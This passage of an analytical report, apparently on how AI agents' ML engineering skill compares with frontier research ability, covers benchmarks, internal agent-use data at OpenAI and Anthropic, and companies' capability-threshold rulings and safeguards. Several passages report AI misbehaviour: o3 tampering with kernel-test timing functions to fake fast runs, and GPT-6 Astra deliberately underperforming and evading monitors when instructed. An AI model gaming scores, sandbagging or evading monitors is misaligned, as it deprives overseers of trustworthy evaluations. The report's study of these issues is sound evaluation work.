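| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% on PostTrainBench | 97% of RE-Bench attempts succeeded |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% of published performance when rebuilding six biological models | 6 of 15 papers passed the integrity check in *Into the Unknown* |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83% of published performance when rebuilding six biological models | 11 of 15 papers passed the same check |

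GPT-4o and o1-preview were both tested on MLE-bench and RE-Bench, and the model that scored higher on one also scored higher on the other. With only two models, the rankings must either match or reverse, so a correlation between them is meaningless. The rankings also match for Astra and Sol, as Astra did better at rebuilding biological models, at finding real research bugs and on the integrity check. Both are OpenAI models and Astra is newer, so this may show little more than that newer models are better.

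RE-Bench is also a weak proxy for frontier research because it mostly tests engineering. If the comparison requires open-ended research, it can include only Astra and Sol, and their papers were about scientific questions rather than frontier AI.

The table also shows that matching percentages is a bad way to measure the lag, because different pairs of scores give opposite results. In October 2024, o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of its attempts on MLE-bench. About six months later, METR had results for o3, which succeeded in 19% of its attempts on RE-Bench. Comparing those two scores puts research engineering half a year behind applied work. Later scores put it ahead, since Opus 4.6 succeeded in 97% of its RE-Bench attempts by February 2026, while the highest reported medal rate on the full MLE-bench is still 78.2%. The comparisons probably conflict because a medal and a pass on RE-Bench are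 different standards.

### How tests can create or hide a gap

Saturation hides differences at the top of a scale. In the illustrative example, the applied score barely moves between years 3 and 4, while the research score jumps from 50% to 90%. Those two years alone might suggest that research was catching up, although the gap between the two difficulties never changed. METR has run into the same limit. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly all the tasks. That interval covers 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the current pace, so a lag of several months could easily go undetected.

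Ho and colleagues warn that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them yet. Research benchmarks are often newer and harder than applied ones, so these estimates could overstate how far research skill lags behind applied skill.

The choice of human baseline can also produce an apparent lag by itself. When Kwa and colleagues compared times on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it. If a tester timed contractors on the applied tasks and experienced insiders on the research tasks, the applied tasks would look longer, and a model's applied horizon would be inflated by the same factor. At 3.6 months per doubling, this would add 8 to 15 months to the apparent lag. Using insiders for the applied tasks and contractors for the research tasks could hide a real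 lag of that size.

Even with consistent baselines, the level of a horizon is much less certain than its growth. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler varied how METR's analysis treats the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set and used estimates for the rest. A lag depends on the difference between two levels, so this uncertainty affects it even if the trend is steady.

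Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, so nobody can say how much better one model is than another. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives an example from METR's data, where tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Converting a tenfold gap into a year of progress works only where difficulty rises steadily with human time.

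A tester could still measure a lag without a common scale by deciding in advance what counts as useful for each skill and recording when a model first reaches it. Two existing results allow a rough estimate. By early 2026, agents had beaten the best published specialist model on every benchmark in Zhong and colleagues' study. Models released months later, including Astra, still failed to meet all of the scientists' conditions in *Into the Unknown*. By those two standards, models became useful for applied machine-learning engineering at least several months before they became useful for frontier AI research. However, the second standard was much stricter than the first, so different standards could give a much shorter lag.

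## What agents do inside AI companies, and what researchers report

Researchers at AI companies decide every day which parts of their work to give to agents, so the companies' records show which agent skills are already useful in frontier AI research. These records are harder to interpret than scores from tests with preset tasks, because the work given to agents changes from month to month and outsiders rarely see it.

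### OpenAI's "research intern"

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal, set the previous autumn, of building an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher, which Kahn (2026) describes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

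Like Trainer, the intern needs someone else to define the task. But the intern can work in a frontier company's code and on its clusters, which Trainer can't do. The definition of the intern doesn't require it to train or validate a specialist model, so a model could be a good intern and still be careless about leakage.

By mid-August, agents at OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June they had run for less time than people worked. OpenAI measured only how long the agents ran, though Kahn calls the result three days of "research output" for each human day. Eight hours of agent time count as one workday whether the agent reaches a dead end or finishes a week of human work.

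OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by Epoch AI's six phases of research, measuring it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model writes. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the total.

Token counts are a poor measure of an agent's influence on research. Suppose an agent writes 50,000 tokens of code for one experiment and 500 tokens recommending the next. Planning makes up only about 1% of its output, even if the researcher always follows the recommendation. Owen's interviewees similarly said that choosing a hypothesis took little of their time but mattered enormously. The small share of tokens spent on planning could mean that agents plan badly, or just that researchers prefer to plan themselves.

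The drop in requests for help is better evidence that agents have replaced some human work. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted less often in one of the main technical-support channels, and as far as OpenAI knows, they didn't take their questions to other people instead. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly, so agents may explain only part of the increase.

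Agents still often needed human help. In the latest six months covered by the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An intervention might correct a bad research decision or only supply a missing file, so this share doesn't show what the agents lacked.

OpenAI used an AI agent (an "agentic classifier") to sort the tasks by outcome. The success rate leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 45 tasks out of 100 clearly succeed, 15 clearly fail and 40 are uncertain, the published rate is 75% (45 ÷ 60), while the true rate could be anywhere from 45% to 85%. This exclusion probably removes many tasks that depend on research judgement, because a researcher may not know for months whether an agent suggested a good direction, whereas they can see at once whether a repaired program runs.

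### Success rates by length and type of task

In November OpenAI published a follow-up called *The jagged frontier*. It estimated how often agents completed delegated tasks without any human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
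| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison, so the numbers don't continue the September series.

OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have delegated different work in October than in March, perhaps because they had learned what agents do well. This could matter because success rates differed widely between tasks. In the follow-up's data for August to mid-October, agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

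Suppose these were the only two kinds of task and the agents never improved. If researchers had delegated only serving code in March, and monitoring had grown to 39% of the tasks by October, the overall success rate would have risen from 25% to 46% (0.39 × 79% + 0.61 × 25%). A change in delegation could produce nearly the whole rise, but only if it were implausibly large. Researchers may also have become more ambitious, since OpenAI reported in September that they were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. If so, the agents improved more than it appears. Better agents probably explain much of the rise, but measuring how much would require giving the March and October models the same tasks.

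Taken at face value, the figures suggest that agents lag by roughly three months on tasks twice as long. Agents reached 35% on the longer tasks in October. If the log-odds of success rose steadily from March to October, they would have reached 35% on the shorter tasks in about late July. The lag is close to the 3.6 months that METR's time horizon takes to double.

The type of work made a much bigger difference. On the log-odds scale, 79% and 25% are 2.42 apart. The two success rates in the table rose by 1.05 and 1.28 in seven months, so at that pace the gap between monitoring and serving code equals 13 to 16 months of progress. The estimate is crude, because the two kinds of work may include tasks of different lengths and researchers chose what to delegate. But it suggests that an agent's ability in one part of a research organisation's work can be more than a year ahead of its ability in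 another.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's code and research

Anthropic's best-known figure is the share of its code that Claude writes. When covering Anthropic's call for a way to pause AI development, The Decoder reported the share as more than 90%, while The Next Web reported 80% in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic said in its October 2026 filing to go public that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September, according to Infobae.

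The share of contributions that AI makes does not show how much productivity has risen. In 2025 the AI safety group Redwood Research guessed that engineers would get less than twice as much done if Claude wrote 90% of their code, partly because AI makes it easy to produce a great deal of code with very little value. The gain would be tenfold if writing code were the whole job and Claude did its 90% instantly.

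Other parts of the job also limit the gain. Suppose writing code takes up 40% of an engineer's week and Claude does 90% of that writing, which saves 36% of the week. The engineer needs 64% of a week for the same work, so output rises by a factor of 1.56 (1 ÷ 0.64). If checking Claude's code takes another 10% of the old week, the factor falls to 1.35. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

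Anthropic measures research more directly in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic extracted about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. It sorted these into 542 categories at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of work and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model rated the result on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5.

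Claude leads a task at level 4, doing most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude finds the fault in a broken data pipeline, repairs it, tests the repair and then asks an engineer whether to put the fix into use. Claude had not reached level 5, full autonomy, in any of the work Anthropic measured. At least 90% of the work was at level 3, where AI collaborates, or above, so Claude collaborated without leading in nearly two-thirds of it.

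The index weights tasks by human working time, which prevents thousands of trivial jobs from dominating it. It also gives little weight to decisions that people make quickly, such as which of two ideas gets a large share of the company's processors. The jump from under 1% to 26% may exaggerate how suddenly Claude improved, because a kind of work counts toward the total only once it reaches level 4. If many kinds of work were just below that level in February, a modest improvement could have pushed them all up to it. Claude also rated its own contribution, and its ratings could be too high or too low.

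METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed roughly 15 employees and examined internal records on models, computing power and staff. The Rundown AI gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace. If that is right, AI contributed 80% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72. Without AI the pace would have been 1.18 times the earlier one, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

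That factor is much smaller than a 90% share of code might suggest, and it is uncertain. The overall acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it was 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. The benchmarks also mostly have clear answers. They can show that Anthropic is making better models sooner, but not whether the ideas behind the improvement came from Claude or from Anthropic's staff.

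### What researchers think of the agents

In interviews for OpenAI's November report, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. When OpenAI asked who had come up with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the interviewees credited people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out about two months later, they said OpenAI's agent Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas.

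This is the most direct evidence on who supplies the ideas, and it suggests that agents were starting to contribute some by the autumn. But the interviewees were judging systems that could replace them, and people often remember their own part in a shared idea more clearly than anyone else's. An agent credited with helping to generate an insight may have done little more than run the analysis in which a person noticed it.

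OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, as EconoTimes reports, 30% of its computing power. A team of ten that would give up four people must expect the other six, with agents, to do about as much as ten people without them. This implies that agents make each person about 1.67 times as productive (10 ÷ 6), less than the twofold gain a researcher would get from an assistant who does as much work as the researcher. The real gain may be lower, because the last few people to join a team often add less than the first few. The question was also hypothetical.

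Most of Owen's interviewees predicted in 2024 that agents good at difficult engineering would significantly accelerate AI research. Agents have since nearly saturated RE-Bench, and METR has found an acceleration at Anthropic that is probably due mostly to AI, so the prediction has held up reasonably well. The sceptics were also right that high scores on engineering tasks wouldn't show that agents could do open-ended research, since even Astra fell short in *Into the Unknown*.

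Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. The researchers broadly agreed that agents would get better at coding and mathematics, and would gradually turn from assistants into autonomous AI developers. They disagreed about what would happen next, and those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at frontier companies. Engineering tests can track the changes the researchers agreed on, but can't settle the disagreement, which depends on whether faster engineering leads to ever faster research or runs into limits elsewhere.

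Of the 25 researchers, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the models best at coding and research for internal use. If they are right, outside testers will learn less and less about frontier research from public models, and company records will become more important.

### Where the divide falls

The records don't support a neat division in which agents can do all the engineering and none of the research. If they did, a company could tell how close a model was to automating frontier research by counting the kinds of job it could do.

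| Work inside an AI company | Evidence about agents |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% success without help |
| Troubleshooting research infrastructure | Researchers ask people for help less often |
| Code for inference and serving | 25% success without help |
| High-level planning | A minimal share of agents' output at OpenAI |
| Ideas for new frontier models | People supplied the sampled ideas for GPT-6 Astra, and Codex helped with GPT-6.2 Astra |

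Monitoring a large training run is specific to frontier work, and the leaf-disease job involves nothing like it. Yet agents monitor runs far better than they write serving code, which is clearly engineering. A large run constantly produces measurements, and an agent can watch them all night. However, the 79% covers watching for problems, and an agent could do that well without knowing whether to stop a very expensive run.

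Agents probably fail at serving code for other reasons. The code has to be correct and fast on many machines at once, and fit into a large system that the agent didn't write. KernelGen 1P and the CUDA tasks have similar requirements, so failure on any of these tasks is weak evidence about an agent's research judgement.

Job titles are therefore a bad guide to what agents can do. A research engineer may both watch training runs and write serving code, and today's agents would be much more useful for watching the runs. A research scientist also does routine work, such as finding out why an experiment crashed. Whether a model matches "a research engineer" depends on which tasks the company has in mind, and OpenAI's High level for self-improvement uses almost exactly this wording.

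There is better evidence that agents are worse at directing research than at carrying it out. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgement, people intervened in most of the longer successful tasks, and people still set the research priorities. Each of these could also reflect habit or caution. A company may keep people in charge of priorities for safety, even if an agent would choose just as well. But the agents in *Into the Unknown* also checked their own work leniently, and taken together, this evidence makes a real gap in judgement the more likely explanation. Codex's contribution to GPT-6.2 Astra is a reason to expect this gap to narrow.

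None of these records measures applied machine-learning engineering separately. Epoch AI designed its phases for frontier work, so they have no separate category for training a specialist model for an outside customer. That work is probably closer to the tasks at which agents succeed, because its goal is clear and its results arrive quickly. An agent could do it well with much less judgement than OpenAI's researchers want from an agent, and the amount of human steering in frontier research is a poor guide to how much a customer would need to provide.

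### Metrics for tracking the gap

Chan and colleagues propose metrics for the automation of AI research because benchmarks may not reflect what happens in practice. One metric is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing power, rather than labour. This share should rise if agents replace researchers, but it would also rise if a company bought more processors for larger training runs. Another metric is how researchers divide their time. If agents take over running experiments but not directing them, researchers should spend less of the week on code and more on choosing and judging experiments. Chan and colleagues also want companies to count incidents in which AI systems subvert oversight.

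Companies have begun to publish related figures. In its November report, OpenAI estimates where researchers directed their effort, but the areas it tracks include subjects such as safety and alignment. A researcher in any of these areas may be writing code, planning experiments or interpreting results, so a breakdown by activity would be more useful for studying the gap. Anthropic reports on oversight as well as automation. According to IT之家, the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and found that its real-time monitor had blocked about 0.002% of them. That share depends on how strict the monitor is, so a rise wouldn't necessarily mean that the agents were behaving worse.

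All this evidence depends on what the companies choose to release. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) calls these voluntary releases "patchy" in *When AI Builds AI* and concludes that existing evidence isn't good enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. METR's assessment shows that outside access can help, but that the public may see little of the result when the company can redact it.

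A company could measure research judgement by recording who proposed each change to its models and whether the change still helped at large scale. If 40% of the researchers' proposals still helped but only 10% of the agents' did, the company could see the difference in judgement even if agents wrote all the code and ran every experiment. The company would have to test a random sample of proposals from each group, because researchers would otherwise pick out the agents' best ideas and raise the agents' score through the researchers' own judgement.

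## How companies have judged their models against the thresholds

When an AI company releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, a safety report that gives the company's judgment on whether the model has reached each threshold. The best cards also explain how the company reached each judgment from the test results. These explanations show how much weight a company gives to applied machine-learning engineering when judging a model against an AI research threshold.

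### OpenAI's rulings from o3 to GPT-6 Astra

In April 2025, o3 and the smaller o4-mini were the first models OpenAI judged under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. Its evidence on AI self-improvement came from five tests: interview questions for research engineers, two sets of general software tasks, code changes that OpenAI employees had made, and the replication of published AI papers. None centred on training a model to reach a target on held-out data.

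Both models solved nearly all 18 interview coding problems. OpenAI gave this little weight because an interview problem takes about an hour, while real research takes from a month to more than a year. A version of o3 without the usual refusals solved 71% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in open-source software. But o3 reproduced only 44% of OpenAI employees' code changes and scored 18% on replicating papers, lower than the older o1, which scored 23%.

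OpenAI ruled both models below High. It said they could "competently execute well-specified coding tasks" but considered such tasks much simpler than the work of a competent research assistant. The same reasoning would apply to Trainer, which is also strongest at well-specified work.

In December 2025 OpenAI "ruled out" High for GPT-5.2-Codex, a model designed for coding agents. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), the evidence now came from four tests, which no longer included the interview questions or general software tasks. OpenAI still used the employees' code changes and ten of the papers, along with 30 competitions from MLE-bench. In the fourth test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, the model had to explain 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day.

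Compared with the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2-Codex did worse on the MLE-bench competitions, better at replicating papers, and about the same on OpenAI-Proof Q&A. OpenAI didn't say what score on any test would have counted as High, so outsiders can't tell how far below the threshold the model was.

The card also describes High as equivalent to a "performant mid-career research engineer", whereas the framework refers to the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher such an engineer as an assistant. A test can compare a model with one engineer, but measuring its effect on a whole research staff requires evidence from the workplace.

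OpenAI replaced most of these tests when it released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places all three models in that family below High. OpenAI dropped Monorepo-Bench because it was near saturation, and OpenAI-Proof Q&A because some of its problems were unsolvable. If five of the 20 problems were unsolvable, even a perfect agent would have scored only 75%. The December ruling relied partly on OpenAI-Proof Q&A, so it had weaker support than it appeared to.

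OpenAI used five tests for GPT-6 Astra in September. Two were applied tests, including a revised version of MLE-bench, the only one of the four December tests that OpenAI kept. However, in its written explanation OpenAI compared only the debugging score with a threshold for High. Astra scored below that threshold, and OpenAI ruled the model below High.

OpenAI therefore counted applied machine-learning engineering as evidence, but didn't say what applied score would change its conclusion. It also described Astra's performance on kernels as strong, so doing well at even very demanding engineering wasn't enough to bring the model up to High.

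### GPT-6.2 Astra reaches High

Less than eleven weeks later, OpenAI judged that GPT-6.2 Astra reached High for AI self-improvement, while GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day, did not. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI calling GPT-6.2 Astra the first such model "we are deploying externally", which leaves open whether a model used only inside the company reached High earlier.

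OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations used to assess the High threshold from "additional informational assessments". This is clearer than the December card, which treated all four tests alike. The distinction would matter for Trainer, because an applied test can count toward a finding that a model has reached the threshold only if it belongs to the first group.

The ruling shows that High can apply to a model before it replaces OpenAI's researchers, who were still setting the research priorities in September. It doesn't mean that a model like Trainer would reach High. OpenAI also rates GPT-6.2 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity, so Astra is a far broader engineer than Trainer.

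### How much proof OpenAI required

OpenAI has been more cautious about biology and cybersecurity than about AI self-improvement. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" and tightened safeguards before making a final determination. It is much easier to say that a capability can't be ruled out than to show that a model has it.

In biology, OpenAI adjusts scores upwards to avoid underestimating a model. Astra refused many questions on a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge and scored 63.33%, below the warning level of 80%. OpenAI counted every refusal as a success, which raised the score to 90%. This put Astra above the warning level on three of the four tests for High instead of two, and OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution.

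OpenAI reported no comparable upper estimate for AI self-improvement, although it acknowledges that its evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do. More time, a better scaffold or further fine-tuning could raise the results. Astra's debugging score is also uncertain because it is based on 41 bugs, which gives a 95% range of about 65% to 91%. If OpenAI's threshold lies in the upper part of that range, chance alone could explain why Astra missed it.

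A low score is also weak evidence if the model may have underperformed deliberately. When OpenAI's tests instructed Astra to underperform in an evaluation and evade its monitors, it could do so without the monitors noticing. This isn't evidence that Astra held back on the self-improvement tests, but it is another reason to treat a score just below a threshold as uncertain. If OpenAI had applied the standard it used for cybersecurity, it might have treated GPT-6 Astra as High for self-improvement in September.

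### Anthropic's rulings

Anthropic used general engineering skill as an early warning under its old two-to-eight-hour checkpoint. Since dropping the checkpoint in 2026, it has judged its models more by the pace of progress and by comparing them with its own staff.

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview shows how the newer approach works. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the model's system card, Anthropic found that capabilities had improved faster than the earlier trend. But it concluded that its concern about automated research did not apply, because it attributed the extra gains to advances by human researchers.

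Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview task-based evaluations, but these can't show whether the model or people were responsible for an advance. A model could get a perfect score on every engineering test and stay below the threshold if people had supplied the ideas that sped up progress. Credit is also hard to divide when a researcher has an idea and agents run the hundred experiments that make it work, because the company could reasonably attribute the result to either.

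METR's later assessment makes this reasoning harder to repeat, because it tentatively attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI assistance. METR's central estimate of that acceleration is also close to the doubling specified in Anthropic's current threshold. If Anthropic accepts these findings, its future rulings may depend on the remaining condition, whether the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

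Anthropic gave a different reason in its ruling on Claude Mythos 5.1, rating the risk from automated AI research as low because the model remained "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". This can be true even though Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, since leading supervised tasks is much easier than replacing their supervisors.

The same report uses a finer scale for biology, with two levels. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 reached the lower level because it could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not reach the higher level because it could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. The scale for AI research has no equivalent lower level for a model that greatly helps non-experts train models but cannot replace an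 expert.

### Google DeepMind's use of RE-Bench

Google DeepMind relies more on a single benchmark, RE-Bench, for its judgment. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average score was below the company's alert threshold, which treats engineering skill as an early warning.

Because this warning depends on an average score, a model could set it off by improving on only one of the five problems. Suppose, for illustration, that the alert threshold were 1.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 2 on speeding up the fine-tuning script and averaged about 1.09 on the other four problems. A model that did no better on those four would reach 1.5 by scoring 3.14 on the script (5 × 1.5 − 4 × 1.09). The human solution runs in 94 seconds, so the model's would have to run in about 30 seconds.

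A false alarm of this kind only leads the company to do some extra testing. The test could also miss a model like Trainer, because Google DeepMind leaves out the GPT-2 problem, which is the closest in RE-Bench to applied machine-learning engineering. Trainer could therefore be excellent at building specialist models while its most relevant skill added nothing to its score.

The companies' rulings give applied engineering very different roles:

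| Model | Ruling on AI research | Role of applied engineering |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Below High | Well-specified tasks not enough |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | High ruled out | One of four tests, with no stated pass mark |
| GPT-6 Astra | Below High | Two of five tests, with no stated pass mark in the text |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | High | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Concern did not apply | Not a basis for the ruling |
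| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Low risk | Not a basis for the ruling |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below the alert threshold | Early warning, through RE-Bench |

### Specialist models in the rulings

None of these rulings treats building specialist models as a capability with its own threshold, but the skill does appear in OpenAI's biology tests. In one, OpenAI gives a model laboratory measurements for about half of 411 variants of SHP2, a well-studied human protein, and asks it to predict the rest. As with the virus-shell test, a natural approach is to train a small model on those measurements.

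OpenAI scores the predictions by R², where 1 means a perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Astra scored 0.40, compared with 0.30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI set the provisional warning level at 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. On the virus-shell test, Astra's score was almost identical to Sol's. Both tests depend on biological knowledge as well as skill at training models, so the scores don't measure either one alone.

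In two further tests, a model must predict how viruses interact with their hosts. In one of these, the agent can use several existing biological AI models, so the test is closer to the applied work of choosing and adapting a pretrained model. Astra scored below the warning level on all four tests, and OpenAI concluded that it had not reached the Critical threshold for biology.

The danger described at the start involves a novice who gets an agent to train a hazardous second model, but these four tests concern a different kind of user. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers models that help experts develop new threats or that do all the work themselves. Its High threshold covers models that help novices, and the tests for High are questions about laboratory work and troubleshooting. None of them requires the agent to train a model, so they don't measure whether a novice could get help indirectly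 by having an agent train a specialist model.

Anthropic gave one of the clearest examples of the skill in its product announcement for Claude Mythos 5. It reported that the model, with only high-level human input, had trained another model that was 100 times smaller than one recently published in *Science* and outperformed it. This is very close to what Trainer does, but the target was harder than in the leaf-disease job.

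Anthropic presented the result as an achievement in science. Because the company evaluates only AI research, a result like this does not directly affect whether a model crosses its threshold. This omission matters more if the subject is hazardous, because a small model could be easier to copy and run than the agent that trained it.

### Whether OpenAI should judge its own models

Critics object that OpenAI decides for itself whether its models have reached a threshold, although it has a strong commercial interest in the answer. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results for o3 and decided that the model was below High. For other risks, OpenAI invites outside testers. SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra's biological capabilities and the security company Irregular tested its cyber capabilities, but OpenAI's section on AI self-improvement contains no outside evaluation.

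OpenAI had previously allowed some outside testing of related skills. METR spent 15 days evaluating early versions of o3 and o4-mini, partly with RE-Bench. OpenAI reports that o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts at a kernel problem, for example by changing the timing functions to record implausibly short runs. METR scored successful cheating as zero when it estimated the time horizon. An evaluator who missed the tampering would have overrated the model, so careful outside testing doesn't always make a higher capability ruling more likely.

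Outside testers can also work fast enough to affect a release. SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October and gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With one layer of safeguards switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests on a test about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release.

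The best reply is that OpenAI has reached a conclusion that was inconvenient for it. Nobody outside the company could have forced it to rate GPT-6.2 Astra at High for AI self-improvement, and Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of OpenAI, credits it for "admitting this rather than dodging". OpenAI can also argue that its staff understand the evidence best, because the tests use its private code and chips and the threshold concerns its own researchers' work.

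Neither point removes the need for an outside check. OpenAI could still release GPT-6.2 Astra after ruling it High, but a Critical ruling would probably interfere much more with its plans, so honesty about the first is only limited evidence of honesty about the second. Companies can also share private evidence with outsiders, as Anthropic did when it let METR examine internal records. Without running every test itself, an outside body could check which tasks OpenAI selected, whether OpenAI set the pass marks in advance, and whether its ruling follows from the results.

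### Whether the Critical level comes too late

The other main criticism is that one indicator of Critical may be met too late. It requires several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. If "several" means six, the company would already have made 30 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace, and most of the change that the threshold is meant to catch could have happened by then.

A defender of OpenAI can answer that High is meant to give a warning before Critical, and that OpenAI has already applied High to GPT-6.2 Astra. The other indicator of Critical, a superhuman research-scientist agent, could also be met before progress has accelerated fivefold. If OpenAI responds strongly enough at High, it matters less that the fivefold indicator comes late.

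That defence depends on how OpenAI responds at High. OpenAI increased monitoring and checked GPT-6.2 Astra's alignment, but Mowshowitz doubts that these steps would be enough "if it mattered most". The earlier indicator of Critical is also hard to rely on because OpenAI hasn't defined it. The criticism is therefore stronger against Critical by itself than against the framework as a whole.

One proposed alternative would have an independent body decide to stop development once a model's 50% time horizon, as measured by METR, reaches two months. Two months is roughly 8.7 working weeks, or 3.1 doublings beyond GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about one week. If each doubling continues to take 3.6 months, models would reach the limit about 11 months after GPT-6 Astra.

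This limit would be much easier to check than "a superhuman research-scientist agent". But METR's tasks mix several kinds of work, so the limit might stop a company whose model, like Trainer, had become an excellent engineer but still couldn't choose a research direction. Measuring the horizon separately for each kind of work would reduce that risk, if METR had enough long tasks of each kind for reliable estimates.

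## What safeguards would cover a model that can build specialist models

OpenAI's High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra triggered certain safeguards. Companies attach different safeguards to different thresholds because thieves, malicious customers and misbehaving models require different defences. An AI research threshold could therefore apply to a model like Trainer without requiring safeguards that stop its users from building a harmful specialist model.

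### What the AI research thresholds require

The only specific safeguard OpenAI lists for High self-improvement is security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. For biology at the same level, it also requires safeguards against misuse before customers get the model. For cybersecurity, it adds safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer never intended. The framework also provides for a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model is at High or Critical in any category. At Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

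A halt may not stop all work. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level for cybersecurity, it paused only the internal work that did not meet its new security rules, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It released the model 27 days later.

Google recommends stronger security for its research levels than for its biology or cybersecurity levels. At the acceleration level, no employee should be able to reach the weights alone. At the automation level, Google would also isolate the weights and strengthen its data centres. Before an outside release or a high-risk internal use, it requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Its safeguards might include monitoring, limits on what the model can do, and "measures for preventing large-scale misuse".

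Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations to the whole industry. Its plans include ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, and an internal team that is better at finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) than the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. It recommends a higher standard for the industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a powerful state, will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting that standard alone.

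| Threshold | Main safeguards | Would they stop a user from building a harmful specialist model? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High self-improvement | Security of weights, misalignment report | No |
| OpenAI, Critical self-improvement | Halt to development | Only while the halt keeps the model from users |
| Google, both research levels | Stronger security, safety case, measures against large-scale misuse | Possibly |
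| Anthropic, its own plans | Security research, logs, alignment assessments, search for jailbreaks | Only indirectly |
| Anthropic, advice to the industry | Strong argument that no user becomes much more dangerous | Yes, if developers follow it |

Google's wording is uncertain because a single novice who builds one dangerous model might not count as "large-scale" misuse.

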